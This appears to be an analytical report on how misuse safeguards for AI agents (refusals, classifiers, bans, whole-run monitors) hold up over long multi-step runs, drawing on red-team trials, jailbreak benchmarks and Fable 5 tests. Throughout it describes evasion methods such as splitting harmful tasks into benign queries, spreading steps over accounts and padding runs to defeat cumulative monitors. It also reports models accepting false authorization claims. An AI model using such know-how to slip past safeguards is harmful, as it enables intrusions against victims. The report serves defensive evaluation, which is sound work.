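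Some evidence suggests that agents tend to repeat their ordinary errors, and their successes, on a given task. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian (2026) from METR's data that when an agent attempts the same task several times, the attempts all succeed or all fail in 83% of cases, against about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. The finding doesn't measure how strongly refusals or bans cluster, which depends on the safeguards as well as on the task.

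### Steps with nothing to catch

A long run can give safeguards few chances to stop it if only some of its steps are exposed. A step is exposed when its content gives a safeguard a real chance of recognising harm. If each of 1,000 steps has a 5% chance of getting the run stopped, the run almost never finishes. If only 30 steps are exposed, each with that 5% chance, and the others carry no risk, the run finishes about 21% of the time (0.95^30 ≈ 0.21). Adding 9,000 harmless steps would not change that.

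Averaging the stop chance over all steps introduces little error here. If 30 of 1,000 steps each have a 5% chance of being stopped and the rest have none, the run survives with probability 0.95^30, or 21%. The average chance is 0.15% per step, which gives 0.9985^1000, or 22%. The formula slightly overstates survival when every run has the same mixture of steps, but differences between runs make it understate survival, sometimes hugely. The serious mistake is to measure the stop chance on openly harmful test requests and apply it to every step of a run.

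The number of exposed steps depends on what the provider has decided to look for. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity work into four groups for Fable 5's classifiers. The classifiers are meant to block all prohibited uses, such as ransomware and the removal of stolen data, and for now also high-risk dual-use work, which includes developing exploits and moving between machines inside a network. Scanning publicly accessible systems counts as low-risk, and Anthropic expects to allow many such requests. Debugging, log analysis and ordinary network administration count as benign.

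An intrusion draws on all four groups, so much of a long run may consist of work that the classifiers are supposed to allow. However, Anthropic still blocks a large fraction of low-risk requests as a safety margin, and a wider margin exposes more steps to blocking but produces more false positives. After the later cuts in Fable's cyber blocks, some of those steps may no longer be exposed.

A misuser can also try to reduce exposure. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) warn in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* that attackers can spread a harmful task over many independent queries that each look benign. Cutting the exposed steps in the example from 30 to 10 would raise survival from 21% to 60%. If the provider instead raised the chance of stopping each of the 30 steps from 5% to 20%, survival would fall to about 0.1%. Better recognition of a few decisive steps can therefore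 lower survival more than any amount of extra screening of harmless ones.

### When a ban ends the account and not the campaign

If the misuser keeps a campaign's results outside the provider's systems and gets access again after each ban, the bans only delay the campaign.

Suppose a campaign needs *W* days of work, the provider bans an account after *D* days of use on average, and regaining access takes *R* days. The campaign then meets about W/D bans and takes

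W × (1 + R/D)

days on average. With 20 days of work, a ban every five days and two days to recover from each, the campaign takes 28 days. If each ban were final and struck at random at the same rate, only about 2% of such campaigns would finish.

A defender can lengthen the campaign by detecting misuse sooner or by making access harder to regain. Cutting the average time to a ban from five days to one lengthens the campaign from 28 days to 60. Keeping detection at five days but raising the time to regain access from two days to ten has the same effect. The two changes are not equally good for victims, because an account that survives for five days may do its worst damage on the first day, and sooner detection also limits what each account can do.

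Neither change stops a patient misuser, but recognising linked accounts can. Let *q* be the chance that, after a ban, the provider connects the misuser's next account with the banned one and shuts the campaign out permanently. With four bans on average, about 67% of campaigns finish if *q* is 10%, and about 14% if *q* is 50%. When the provider detects misuse within a day, there are 20 bans on average, and only 14% of campaigns finish even if *q* is 10%. The chances multiply again, but over accounts, and fast detection becomes much more valuable because each extra ban gives the provider another chance to link accounts.

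### From red-team effort to an estimate of risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) counts the misuser's time instead of giving each step a chance of being stopped. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. This one is for a hypothetical developer of an AI assistant. The misusers are novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

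The developer starts with a set of harmful requests that experts consider representative of such an attempt. It then pays members of a red team to get past its safeguards and obtain answers, in any order and with any wording. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as an unguarded assistant). This produces a curve for each person, showing the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent evading safeguards.

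AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that testing all the safeguards at once is often hard. Repeatedly banning red-teamers, for example, would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks and make their results more erratic. So the developer doesn't ban anyone in the main test. It tells red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their time. A separate red team sets the size of the penalty by trying to get past the identity checks for new accounts. Expert judgement covers methods that would be illegal to try.

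From all the curves together, the developer estimates E(r), the total time needed to evade the safeguards for *r* requests. (This E is a quantity of time, not an average as in the inequality above.) Let *Q* be the number of requests a novice would make per day to an unguarded assistant, and let p_pre(t) and p_post(t) be the chances of success after *t* days without and with safeguards. The model assumes that safeguards delay a novice's progress without otherwise changing it:

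p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

For example, suppose a novice makes two requests a day and needs 60 answers. Without safeguards, this takes 30 days. If evading the safeguards adds 45 days, including time lost to bans, the novice has the same chance of success on day 75 as they would have had on day 30 without them.

Whether the delay prevents harm depends on how long people keep trying. Experts therefore estimate f(t), the distribution of the time that novices are willing to spend, as well as the number of attempts per year *a* and the average damage per success *D*. The yearly risk is

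a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

To continue the example, suppose an attempt has no chance of success before the 60th answer and a 10% chance once the novice has it. If 40% of novices would persist for the 30 days this takes without safeguards, but only 5% for the 75 days it takes with them, 100 attempts produce an average of 4 successes without safeguards and 0.5 with them. To estimate the risk that the assistant adds, the developer multiplies the average number of successes by the damage per success and subtracts the risk that would exist with no AI assistant.

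This approach handles a standing weakness much better than multiplication does. If a red-teamer finds a universal jailbreak after 40 hours and then gets every remaining answer within minutes, the curve shows that pattern. Clymer and colleagues assume that the developer updates its safeguards against known jailbreaks every 24 hours, but a red-teamer could work through the whole set of requests before the first update. In the test, the update therefore comes after 24 hours or three fulfilled requests, whichever is sooner, on the assumption that a novice couldn't use more than three answers in a day.

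That assumption is reasonable for a novice who has to carry out each piece of advice by hand, but much less reasonable for an agent that acts on an answer immediately. The safety case also gives the developer a month to respond when risk approaches the limit. In one simulation with example parameters, risk took three months to cross the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a month was enough. Clymer and colleagues write that a month would be too slow if the jailbreak allowed large-scale harm within days, and they leave such fast threats as an open question. An automated intrusion may well be such a threat.

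The model treats attempts as independent and evenly spread over the year, and the simulation assumes that a new jailbreak doesn't lead to more attempts. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the model's assumptions are false, but think a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values. Such values seem hardest to choose for a public jailbreak, which could help many misusers in the same week and lead others to try.

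### A stop chance that moves

The chance of being stopped can also change during a campaign. It rises if the provider gathers evidence against an account, as with OpenAI's threshold on suspicious activity, or repairs the weakness that a jailbreak relies on. A repair affects every run that uses the jailbreak, so it can end many campaigns at once, even ones that had looked safe. Some weaknesses last longer, and Anthropic's framework allows a higher severity rating for jailbreaks that exploit a fundamental capability and will take a long time to patch.

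The stop chance falls if the misuser learns which requests the safeguards tend to block and stops sending them. Davies describes attackers and defenders adapting to each other, with more sophisticated attacks appearing as defences improve, so the stop chance may rise and fall several times during a long campaign.

The table compares three invented cases in which the stop chance averages about 1% over the first 200 steps. In the rising case, it starts near zero and rises by 0.01 percentage points per step, reaching 2% at step 200 and 4% at step 400. In the falling case, it starts at 2% and falls at the same rate, reaching zero after step 200.

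| Stop chance | Survives 50 steps | Survives 100 steps | Survives 200 steps | Survives 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 61% | 37% | 13% | 2% |
| Rising | 88% | 60% | 13% | 0.03% |
| Falling | 41% | 22% | 13% | 13% |

A test that measured survival only at 200 steps would show no difference between these safeguards. At 400 steps, a misuser is over 400 times as likely to finish in the falling case as in the rising one. But the rising safeguard lets most runs complete their first 100 steps, which may be enough for a short attack.

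Differences between runs can hide a rising chance of being stopped. Vaupel and Yashin describe a group in which 95% of members face a steadily growing risk and 5% face none. The group's rate rises at first and then falls, because the immune members make up a growing share of those who remain. They suggest that divorce rates, which follow this pattern, may peak after a few years of marriage even if no individual couple's risk does. Similarly, a monitor that gets better at recognising misuse with every step could seem to weaken late in long runs because it has already caught nearly everyone it can.

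### What to measure

A provider's average number of stops per request isn't enough to determine which of these models is right, and it varies with run length even when the safeguards stay the same. In the 90/10 example, the average is 1% at the first step, about 0.11% over complete runs of up to 100 steps, and about 0.011% over runs of up to 1,000 steps. It falls because the runs that nothing can stop contribute most of the requests.

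The useful figure is the share of runs that safeguards have not stopped after 10, 100 and 1,000 steps. To estimate it, an evaluator records the step at which each run first encountered a refusal, a block or a ban, and whether the run continued afterwards. Many runs end because the agent finished, failed or ran out of turns. Survival analysis counts these runs as at risk up to their last step and excludes them after that, so they aren't counted as runs that the safeguards stopped or could never have stopped.

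The average of 27 turns before a flag in Anthropic's ExploitBench result fits two patterns equally well. One is the constant 4% chance per turn estimated earlier, and the other is 20 turns of ordinary programming with no chance of a flag, followed by a chance of about 14% per turn. About 31% of attempts would draw a flag within the first ten turns under the first pattern, and none would under the second. The full list of turn numbers at which flags occurred would show which pattern is closer.

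To separate differences between runs from changes within them, an evaluator has to run the same task with the same jailbreak repeatedly. If some combinations always get through and others never do, the chances are not independent. Repeated runs are still uncommon in agent tests, and *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which runs each of 500 tasks ten times, notes that related work too often relies on a single run. Repeating a task at one length isn't enough to show whether its risk rises or falls. Zhao recommends observing the same task at several lengths, for instance by testing the opening of a long task by itself. An evaluator of safeguards would also have to vary the number of exposed steps separately from the total, because a longer run may simply contain more exposed steps.

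A provider's own logs can supply only part of this. They show when the provider stopped misuse it recognised, but the runs that matter most for the long end of the curve are those it never recognised and so counts as legitimate traffic. Red-team runs avoid this problem because the evaluator knows from the start which runs have a harmful aim.

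## Does a jailbreak that works on one query carry through a multi-step task?

Whether a jailbreak carries through a multi-step task depends mainly on whether a separate classifier screens the run. In tests without one, a jailbreak that worked on the opening request usually carried the agent through a short harmful task. Against strong classifiers, testers often got single answers or a few steps but failed to complete the whole task. Testers hardly ever reported how many steps a jailbreak lasted, so the effect of classifiers is much clearer than the effect of run length.

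### Agents without an outside classifier

Until 2024, researchers had tested jailbreaks almost entirely on chatbots. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly et al., 2025), a benchmark first released in October 2024, tests them on agents. It contains 110 openly malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, cybercrime, harassment and terrorism. Each task has four versions, which differ in how detailed they are and whether they include a hint about which tool to use first, for a total of 440.

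An agent needs between two and eight different tools to finish a task, and usually has to use information from one tool call in the next. In one task, it must find a seller of fake passports, open the seller's web page and send an order to the right address. The tools are simulated, so the search returns prepared results and no real email is sent. No outside classifier screens the run.

Most of the grading uses fixed checks, such as whether the agent called the tools in the right order and used the right address. A language model judges only narrow points, such as whether an email is on topic. The harm score is the average share of these checks that the agent passes, so an agent that starts a task and then gets it wrong earns partial credit. A separate judge checks every message in the run for refusals, because agents sometimes refuse only after several tool calls.

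The researchers then added a jailbreak written for chatbots. They had tuned it mainly on one task outside the main test set. They used the same version for every model and allowed one attempt per task.

| Model | Refusals, no jailbreak | Refusals, jailbreak | Harm score, no jailbreak | Harm score, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.9% | 13.6% | 48.4% | 72.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.2% | 16.7% | 13.5% | 68.7% |
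| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.4% | 3.5% | 15.7% | 56.1% |

Some models hardly needed a jailbreak. Mistral Large 2 refused 1.1% of the plain requests and had a harm score of 82.2%.

A jailbroken model may comply but do the work badly, which would make the jailbreak much less useful for a long task. To check for this, Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote a harmless counterpart to every harmful task, on the same topic, and compared the agent's score on the harmful tasks it didn't refuse with its score on the harmless ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9% on the harmful tasks and 82% on the harmless ones, while GPT-4o scored 84.2% and 89.9%. The tasks that a model refuses may be harder or easier than the rest, so the comparison is imperfect, but it gives little sign that the jailbreak damaged the agents' competence.

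These results show that one opening jailbreak can last for a handful of steps, but not whether it would last for a hundred. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused in about 17% of jailbroken runs. If nearly all those refusals came in the first message, about 83% of 100-step runs would still finish without a refusal. If the risk was spread evenly over, say, four steps, it was about 4.5% per step, and only about 1% of 100-step runs would finish. The headline figures are consistent with both cases because they count refusals per run, not per step.

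Harm scores rose when the researchers sampled five attempts at each task and kept the best. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 65.1% to 79.7%, and GPT-4o's from 70.7% to 83.7%. Only part of this gain can come from getting around refusals. Mistral Large 2 had refused none of the jailbroken tasks in the main test, but its score rose even more, from 67.4% to 90.8%, presumably because how well it did the work varied between attempts.

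A short instruction to refuse harmful requests raised the refusal rate under the jailbreak from 14% to 89% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 67% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but made no difference for Mistral Large 2. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that they had not adapted the jailbreak to this instruction, so an attacker who did might undo some of the increase. Someone misusing an agent through an API also usually writes its instructions, and is unlikely to include this one. The result is more relevant to providers, who can change a model's defences while a campaign is under way.

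AgentHarm leaves out most of what would make a real campaign difficult. Its tasks are short and fairly easy, the user sends only one message, and no provider bans anyone. The models it tested are also two years old.

### What newer models refuse by themselves

Anthropic runs its own tests of agentic misuse before each major release. For Mythos 5, it gave a coding agent 61 malicious requests, such as writing malware, and 61 sensitive but allowed requests, running each ten times. A separate set of 112 harmful tasks tested an agent that operates a computer. The classifiers were off, so the refusals came from the model itself. Fable 5 has the same weights and should behave the same way before its classifiers intervene.

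| Model | Refuses malicious coding requests | Completes permitted coding requests | Refuses malicious computer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.6% | 97.3% | 84.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 95.4% | 91.1% | 93.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 81.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.3% | 99.6% | 85.7% |

Mythos 5 is the most capable model in the table but not the most likely to refuse. It accepted about 10% of the malicious coding requests, roughly twice the share Opus 4.8 accepted, and refused almost no permitted requests. A model with this balance annoys fewer legitimate users but depends more on its classifiers to stop malicious ones.

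The 10% could mean that the model accepts each request about one time in ten, or that it always accepts about six of the 61 requests and never accepts the rest. Retrying would help a misuser only in the first case. If Anthropic published the results of the ten repetitions for each request, readers could tell which case is closer to the truth.

Later Claude models don't follow a simple trend. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refuses more legitimate ones. Sonnet 5 also tends to raise concerns about a request's purpose earlier in a conversation, before it starts the work. Anthropic reported that Opus 5 behaves broadly like Opus 4.8 in long conversations. It also found that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer tasks about as often as other recent Claude models.

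*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, identifies a relative weakness in Mythos 5.1, its tendency to accept claims of authorisation that it can't verify and to cooperate with misuse. This could matter more for an agent than for a chatbot, because a false claim that the model accepts at the start stays in the record that the agent's software sends with every later step. The misuser may not have to persuade the model again.

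A longer conversation history can also make refusal more likely. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 over long conversations, a simulated user asked for the parts of a covert influence campaign one at a time, presenting each as a separate technical question. The model declined the later requests because of what the earlier ones had already produced. Reviewers considered this ability to judge a conversation as a whole its clearest strength. They also found that it sometimes gave more technical detail than necessary early on, before the user's aim was clear. For a model that behaves this way, the chance of refusal would start low and rise during the run.

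All of these figures describe harmful requests made to the model alone, so they are closer to AgentHarm's results without a jailbreak than to its results with one. They can't show how much a good jailbreak would reduce a newer model's resistance.

### Getting six answers is easier than getting eight

The red-team trials of Constitutional Classifiers++, Anthropic's screening system for weapons-related requests, came closer to measuring sustained success. Cunningham and colleagues gave testers eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offered up to $35,000 for a single strategy that got all eight answered.

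Graders first asked an unguarded model the same questions and listed the key points in its answers. A tester's answer passed if it covered at least half of the points in the unguarded answer. An attack that got more than five passing answers counted as a "high-risk vulnerability". The trials covered all four designs described earlier.

| Design | Red-team queries | Attacks that answered six or more | Attacks that answered all eight |
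|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheap classifier, then strong classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Of the 21 attacks that got answers to at least six of the eight questions, only five got all eight. The drop is far steeper when measured from a single answer, as Anthropic's earlier public challenge showed.

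The one serious attack on the final system took 30 hours to find. Four complete attacks on the oldest design took an average of 27 hours each, by the testers' own estimates, and the single complete attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

The numbers in the last column are too small to show that the newer designs stop universal jailbreaks. Even if the final system had been as weak as the oldest one, testers sending 198,000 queries would have had roughly a one-in-three chance of finding no complete attack. The trials also changed over time, with four new questions and different rewards. Expert testers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the third design, though Cunningham and colleagues write that this took substantial effort and automated tools.

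The test measures how many different requests one technique can cover, which is only part of what a long run requires. Its eight questions don't depend on one another, and a tester who fails on one can keep trying. In the final trial, testers made about 114 attempts per hour of work. An ordinary customer who sent probing requests at that rate would give the provider a lot to detect.

Jailbreaks that get past classifiers can also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions using two attacks that had worked against the oldest classifier design. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and to 32.3% with the other. AgentHarm found almost no such loss, but its jailbreak only had to stop the model from refusing and didn't have to hide anything from a separate classifier.

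A much smaller loss would still make an agent less likely to finish a multi-step task. If a task needs 20 correct decisions in a row, an agent that gets each one right 99% of the time finishes about 82% of the time. At 97% per decision, it finishes about 54% of the time. A jailbreak could therefore get past every check and still leave the agent unable to complete the task.

### Fable 5 on multi-step attacks

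The tests most relevant to agents are the ones Anthropic and outside teams ran on Fable 5's cyber safeguards in the weeks around its launch. Anthropic wrote offensive tasks, including exploiting flaws, building ransomware and taking over a target system. Some tasks needed only a few tool calls, while others needed long interactions. Anthropic chose tasks that its older models Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would suggest the safeguards had stopped the model, not that it lacked the skill.

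The UK's AISI provided the clearest evidence that a jailbreak can work on single questions without working reliably through a long task. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. About two days later, they had extended it to agents, where it sometimes allowed several malicious tool calls in a row. They could not yet get the model to complete long tasks reliably, and they were still modifying the attack when Fable 5 launched.

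AISI called these results interim. It had little time to adapt its methods to long agentic tasks, and it warned against using the hours spent to compare Fable 5 with other models. It also didn't say how many steps "multiple steps" meant, so its result can't be used to calculate a half-life. Still, the same team using the same approach got answers to single queries and then partial runs of multi-step tasks, but had not completed a full run.

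Anthropic's automated test allows a more direct comparison between safeguards. The attacker was a version of Opus 4.7 without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, and it tried to steer other models through the shorter tasks. It had up to 400 turns with the target model and could go back or start again after being blocked.

| Target model | Share of tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, default safeguards | 73% |
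| Opus 4.8, default safeguards | 57% |
| Fable 5 | 5% |

Fable 5 is the strongest of the three models, so the drop must come from its safeguards. The result is more informative because the attacker could retry. Suppose a task had ten steps exposed to the safeguards, which missed each one 5% of the time, independently on every attempt. The attacker would then need about 200 attempts on average and would usually finish within its 400 turns. But it completed only 5% of tasks, which suggests that Fable's classifiers blocked the decisive steps almost every time, even after repeated attempts. The attacker may also have been unimaginative, although it completed most of the tasks on Opus 4.8.

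Anthropic doesn't regard the remaining 5% as a serious weakness, because some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses. The test also didn't ban accounts, and a real account with so many blocked requests would probably attract attention.

Outside companies mostly tested Opus 4.8 behind safeguards very similar to Fable's. One of them, Trajectory Labs, carried a jailbreak through a whole multi-step task, getting the model to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. The team had developed its approach against an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to make it work on the launch version. It also found jailbreaks for several simpler tasks, but those didn't carry over to other tasks. In roughly five more days with a published attack method, it got some single answers and made limited progress on agentic work, but didn't find a universal jailbreak.

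This is the best counterexample to the idea that classifiers always interrupt a long run, but it took five days. A misuser who needs that long for each new task loses most of the speed that makes an agent attractive, unless they can repeat the same task against many targets.

10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get the model to produce ransomware and failed. It found that the classifiers reacted to more than risky words and detected the overall operation once enough of its pieces had appeared together. If that holds more widely, the chance of a block rises as a run reveals more of its purpose, and a jailbreak that works on the first request may fail on the fifteenth even if the provider has changed nothing. Another company, ALICE, found that the classifiers blocked borderline requests inconsistently, but it couldn't get the model to complete any of the tasks.

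Another partner, which Anthropic doesn't name, sent Fable 5 single harmful requests and found that it complied with none of them, with or without 30 publicly known jailbreaks. AISI had needed only a few hours to get answers to such requests with its own jailbreak. Resisting every public jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that a model would resist a new one built by a skilled team.

Anthropic also ran a bug bounty with Gray Swan, an AI testing company. By 5 June, participants in the public part had made about 100,000 attempts and spent around 1,000 hours, by Anthropic's estimate. They found no universal jailbreak, but they found two that each worked on a single task, both among the simpler ones. The participants were attacking Opus 4.8, protected by the same classifier as Fable 5 and a probe trained for Opus 4.8, but ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class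 AI model* reports that Anthropic cited the 1,000 hours as evidence for Fable 5 at launch.

A private competition on Fable 5 itself had received 2,000 submissions and produced no successful jailbreak. This result adds limited evidence because, at the public competition's success rate, 2,000 submissions would have had only about a 4% chance of containing even one success. Unlike a real misuser, participants also couldn't automate attacks on a large scale, because they had no API access, and couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block.

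According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said that the US government, AISI and other organisations had together spent thousands of hours testing before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. That claim is narrow enough to be consistent with the findings above that AISI was making progress and Trajectory Labs had completed a real attack task. Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and planned to repair them quickly if someone published a universal jailbreak. A defence that makes jailbreaks slow and difficult to find keeps most misusers from starting, but it protects much less against someone who already has a working one.

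These tests make it likely that strong classifiers greatly reduce how long a jailbreak keeps working in a multi-step task, but they aren't enough to estimate how often one would survive 100 or 1,000 steps. The only published average for when safeguards step in comes from ExploitBench, where a flag came after an average of 27 turns. In that test, the agent was given its offensive task openly.

### The disputed jailbreaks and the suspension

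Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that users took only days to bypass the model's restriction on creating cyberattacks. Anthropic disputed such claims. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* attributes disputes of this kind to definitions, because each side measures something different. A researcher who gets one answer that should have been blocked has found a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, but a company that promised only to prevent universal jailbreaks can still say that its safeguards held.

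Researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after their release. The order barred access for foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company suspended both models for everyone because it couldn't check nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

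Anthropic argued that the technique gave access to nothing specific to Fable 5. In its tests, less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It described the work as routine defence that the classifiers block only as a safety margin. This is the company's own assessment of a finding that led to its product being taken off the market, but the claims are specific enough for others to check. Anthropic also reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

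Before the return, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. But it also produced more false positives in ordinary coding and debugging, which make up most of a harmless agent's work.

Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the technique enabled an agent to complete an intrusion. It got one kind of answer, with one working demonstration. Under Anthropic's classification, this is a minor jailbreak, which reaches only into the safety margin. Narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unlock one dangerous behaviour, and universal jailbreaks are more serious. At the end of June, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 but expected people to find more jailbreaks of some kind.

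### Grading how serious a jailbreak is

The dispute led Anthropic to propose a common scale, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. In the early version that Anthropic published, a jailbreak gets a score on four axes:

| Axis | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes an attacker far beyond existing tools, including other AI models |
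| Breadth | The same technique works on many targets, tasks or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into a working attack takes little effort or skill with language models |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find |

The sum of the scores determines the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the level, for instance if several jailbreaks are more dangerous together, but they can't lower it. A jailbreak with no capability gain gets CJS-0 whatever its other qualities.

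Capability gain depends on what else is available at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw then, before any other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Anthropic uses the same reasoning in its defence against the Amazon report.

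None of the four axes measures how many steps of a task a jailbreak survives. Breadth comes closest, but a technique can work once on each of 50 tasks and still fail whenever a run gets long enough for the classifiers to detect its purpose. Ease of weaponization captures part of what breadth misses, because a jailbreak that needs many retries scores lower. Weaknesses that take a long time to repair are rated higher, but that reflects how many days the jailbreak stays usable.

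Within hours, AISI had a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single questions. The jailbreak later worked across several steps, and might eventually have worked for whole tasks. Under the draft, a reviewer could record that progress only indirectly, by judging that a longer run gives the attacker a larger capability gain.

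## Can a monitor that reads the whole run catch what single steps hide?

A safeguard that screens requests can detect misuse only if something harmful appears in the material it examines. A misuser can try to avoid detection by splitting a harmful task into parts that each look ordinary, sending them as separate requests and combining the answers elsewhere, which researchers call decomposition. Brown and colleagues give the example of people who used language models to get remote jobs under false identities. They asked for help with cover letters and interview questions, as honest applicants often do. The operators of GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025, also split up their work.

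Agents work in small steps even when nobody is hiding anything. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) suggests that this is partly why such agents are hard to monitor, since a single low-level action rarely gives enough context to reveal harm.

Brown and colleagues wrote 50 multiple-choice biology questions that well-guarded models refuse and weak models get wrong, to measure how much splitting up a task helps a misuser. A weak model split each question into parts, sent them to a stronger model and worked out an answer from the replies. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the questions correctly when asked directly, but the weak model answered 50.6% correctly with its help. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 3% and 46%. Both models still refused more than half of the parts, so splitting a task reduces refusals but doesn't remove them.

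The parts of a split-up question are also harder to detect than ordinary jailbreaks. Brown and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5. Llama Guard, an open-weight safety classifier, scored 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on the parts. After training on examples of both, it scored 0.89 on jailbreaks and 0.76 on the parts.

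*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tested whether spreading the parts of a harmful task across turns or sessions makes an attempt more likely to succeed. The study gave nine models the same two split-up tasks, building a phishing kit and assembling an incendiary weapon, in a single prompt, over several turns of one conversation, or in separate sessions. An attempt succeeded if it produced at least half of the items on a checklist. The success rate rose from 18.7% with one prompt to 26% with several turns and 37.4% with separate sessions. Two of the models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, showed no meaningful increase.

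A whole-run monitor tries to close this gap by judging each step in the light of earlier steps, sessions or accounts.

### How weak evidence adds up

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald worked out how to reach a decision from evidence that arrives piece by piece. Applied to an agent, his sequential test compares how probable each step would be in a misuse run and in an honest one:

z(i) = ln( P(step i | misuse) / P(step i | honest) )

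The log-likelihood ratio is positive when a step is more typical of misuse and negative when it is more typical of honest work. The monitor adds up these values across the run and acts when the total crosses a threshold.

Suppose the log-likelihood ratio per step averages 0.05 during misuse. A typical step is then only about 5% more probable in a misuse run than in an honest one, a difference no reviewer would notice. If the monitor acts when the whole record is 10,000 times as probable under misuse as under honest work, its threshold is the natural logarithm of 10,000, or about 9.2. At 0.05 per step, reaching that threshold takes about 184 steps on average.

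During honest work the values average below zero, so the total tends to fall. If the monitor's probabilities are right, the chance that an honest run ever crosses the threshold is at most 1 in 10,000, however long the run lasts. This is because the ratio of the two probabilities averages exactly 1 over honest runs, so at most 1 in 10,000 of them can reach a ratio of 10,000.

The table compares this monitor with a screen that uses the same values but judges each step alone. The values are assumed to follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.32, centred on 0.05 for misuse and −0.05 for honest work. The single-step screen blocks any step whose value is above a cutoff chosen so that misuse runs also last 184 steps on average.

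| Length of run | Misuse caught, adding up | Misuse caught, single steps | Honest runs stopped, adding up | Honest runs stopped, single steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | 0.2% | 24% | at most 0.01% | 10% |
| 100 steps | 11% | 42% | at most 0.01% | 19% |
| 200 steps | 64% | 66% | at most 0.01% | 34% |
| 400 steps | 97% | 89% | at most 0.01% | 57% |
| 1,000 steps | nearly 100% | 99.6% | at most 0.01% | 88% |

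The single-step screen catches more of the short runs, but it stops too many honest runs to be usable. A provider would have to raise its cutoff until it caught almost nothing. Adding up the evidence across steps makes a long run risky for the misuser even when no single step is suspicious, with almost no effect on honest users.

Monitoring the whole run works only if the monitor can link the steps. If the misuser spreads 1,000 steps evenly over ten accounts, each account has an 11% chance of crossing the threshold, so the provider catches about one of the ten. With 100 accounts of ten steps each, it would catch almost none.

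Harmful and honest work must also differ on average. A tester whom a company pays to break into its network does much the same work as a criminal, and the total would rise for both. A misuser can shrink the difference by mixing in ordinary work. In the example, each ordinary step lowers the total by 0.05 on average, so adding one ordinary step per harmful step cancels the rise. This doubles the number of steps but may have few other drawbacks for the misuser.

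The simple total also gives an account credit for its past. After 500 honest steps it stands at about −25, and a misuser who then took over the account could expect some 680 steps before the monitor acted. *SafeDream* (2026), a system for detecting jailbreaks that unfold over a conversation, uses a variant called CUSUM (cumulative sum), which never lets the total fall below zero:

G(t) = max(0, G(t−1) + Λ(t) − κ)

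Here Λ(t) is the log-odds risk score of turn *t*, and κ is its average in harmless conversations. This removes the credit but also the guarantee for honest runs, so an honest account that stays active long enough will eventually set off an alarm.

### Monitors tested on misuse

Brown and colleagues tested a monitor with a simpler form of memory. For each user, it kept up to 30 of the most suspicious prompts from a history of 10 to 400, and a language model judged them together. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. With the smaller Llama Guard, which they had trained on the attacks, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. When the attacker mixed in ordinary prompts, false positives still increased for every classifier they tried.

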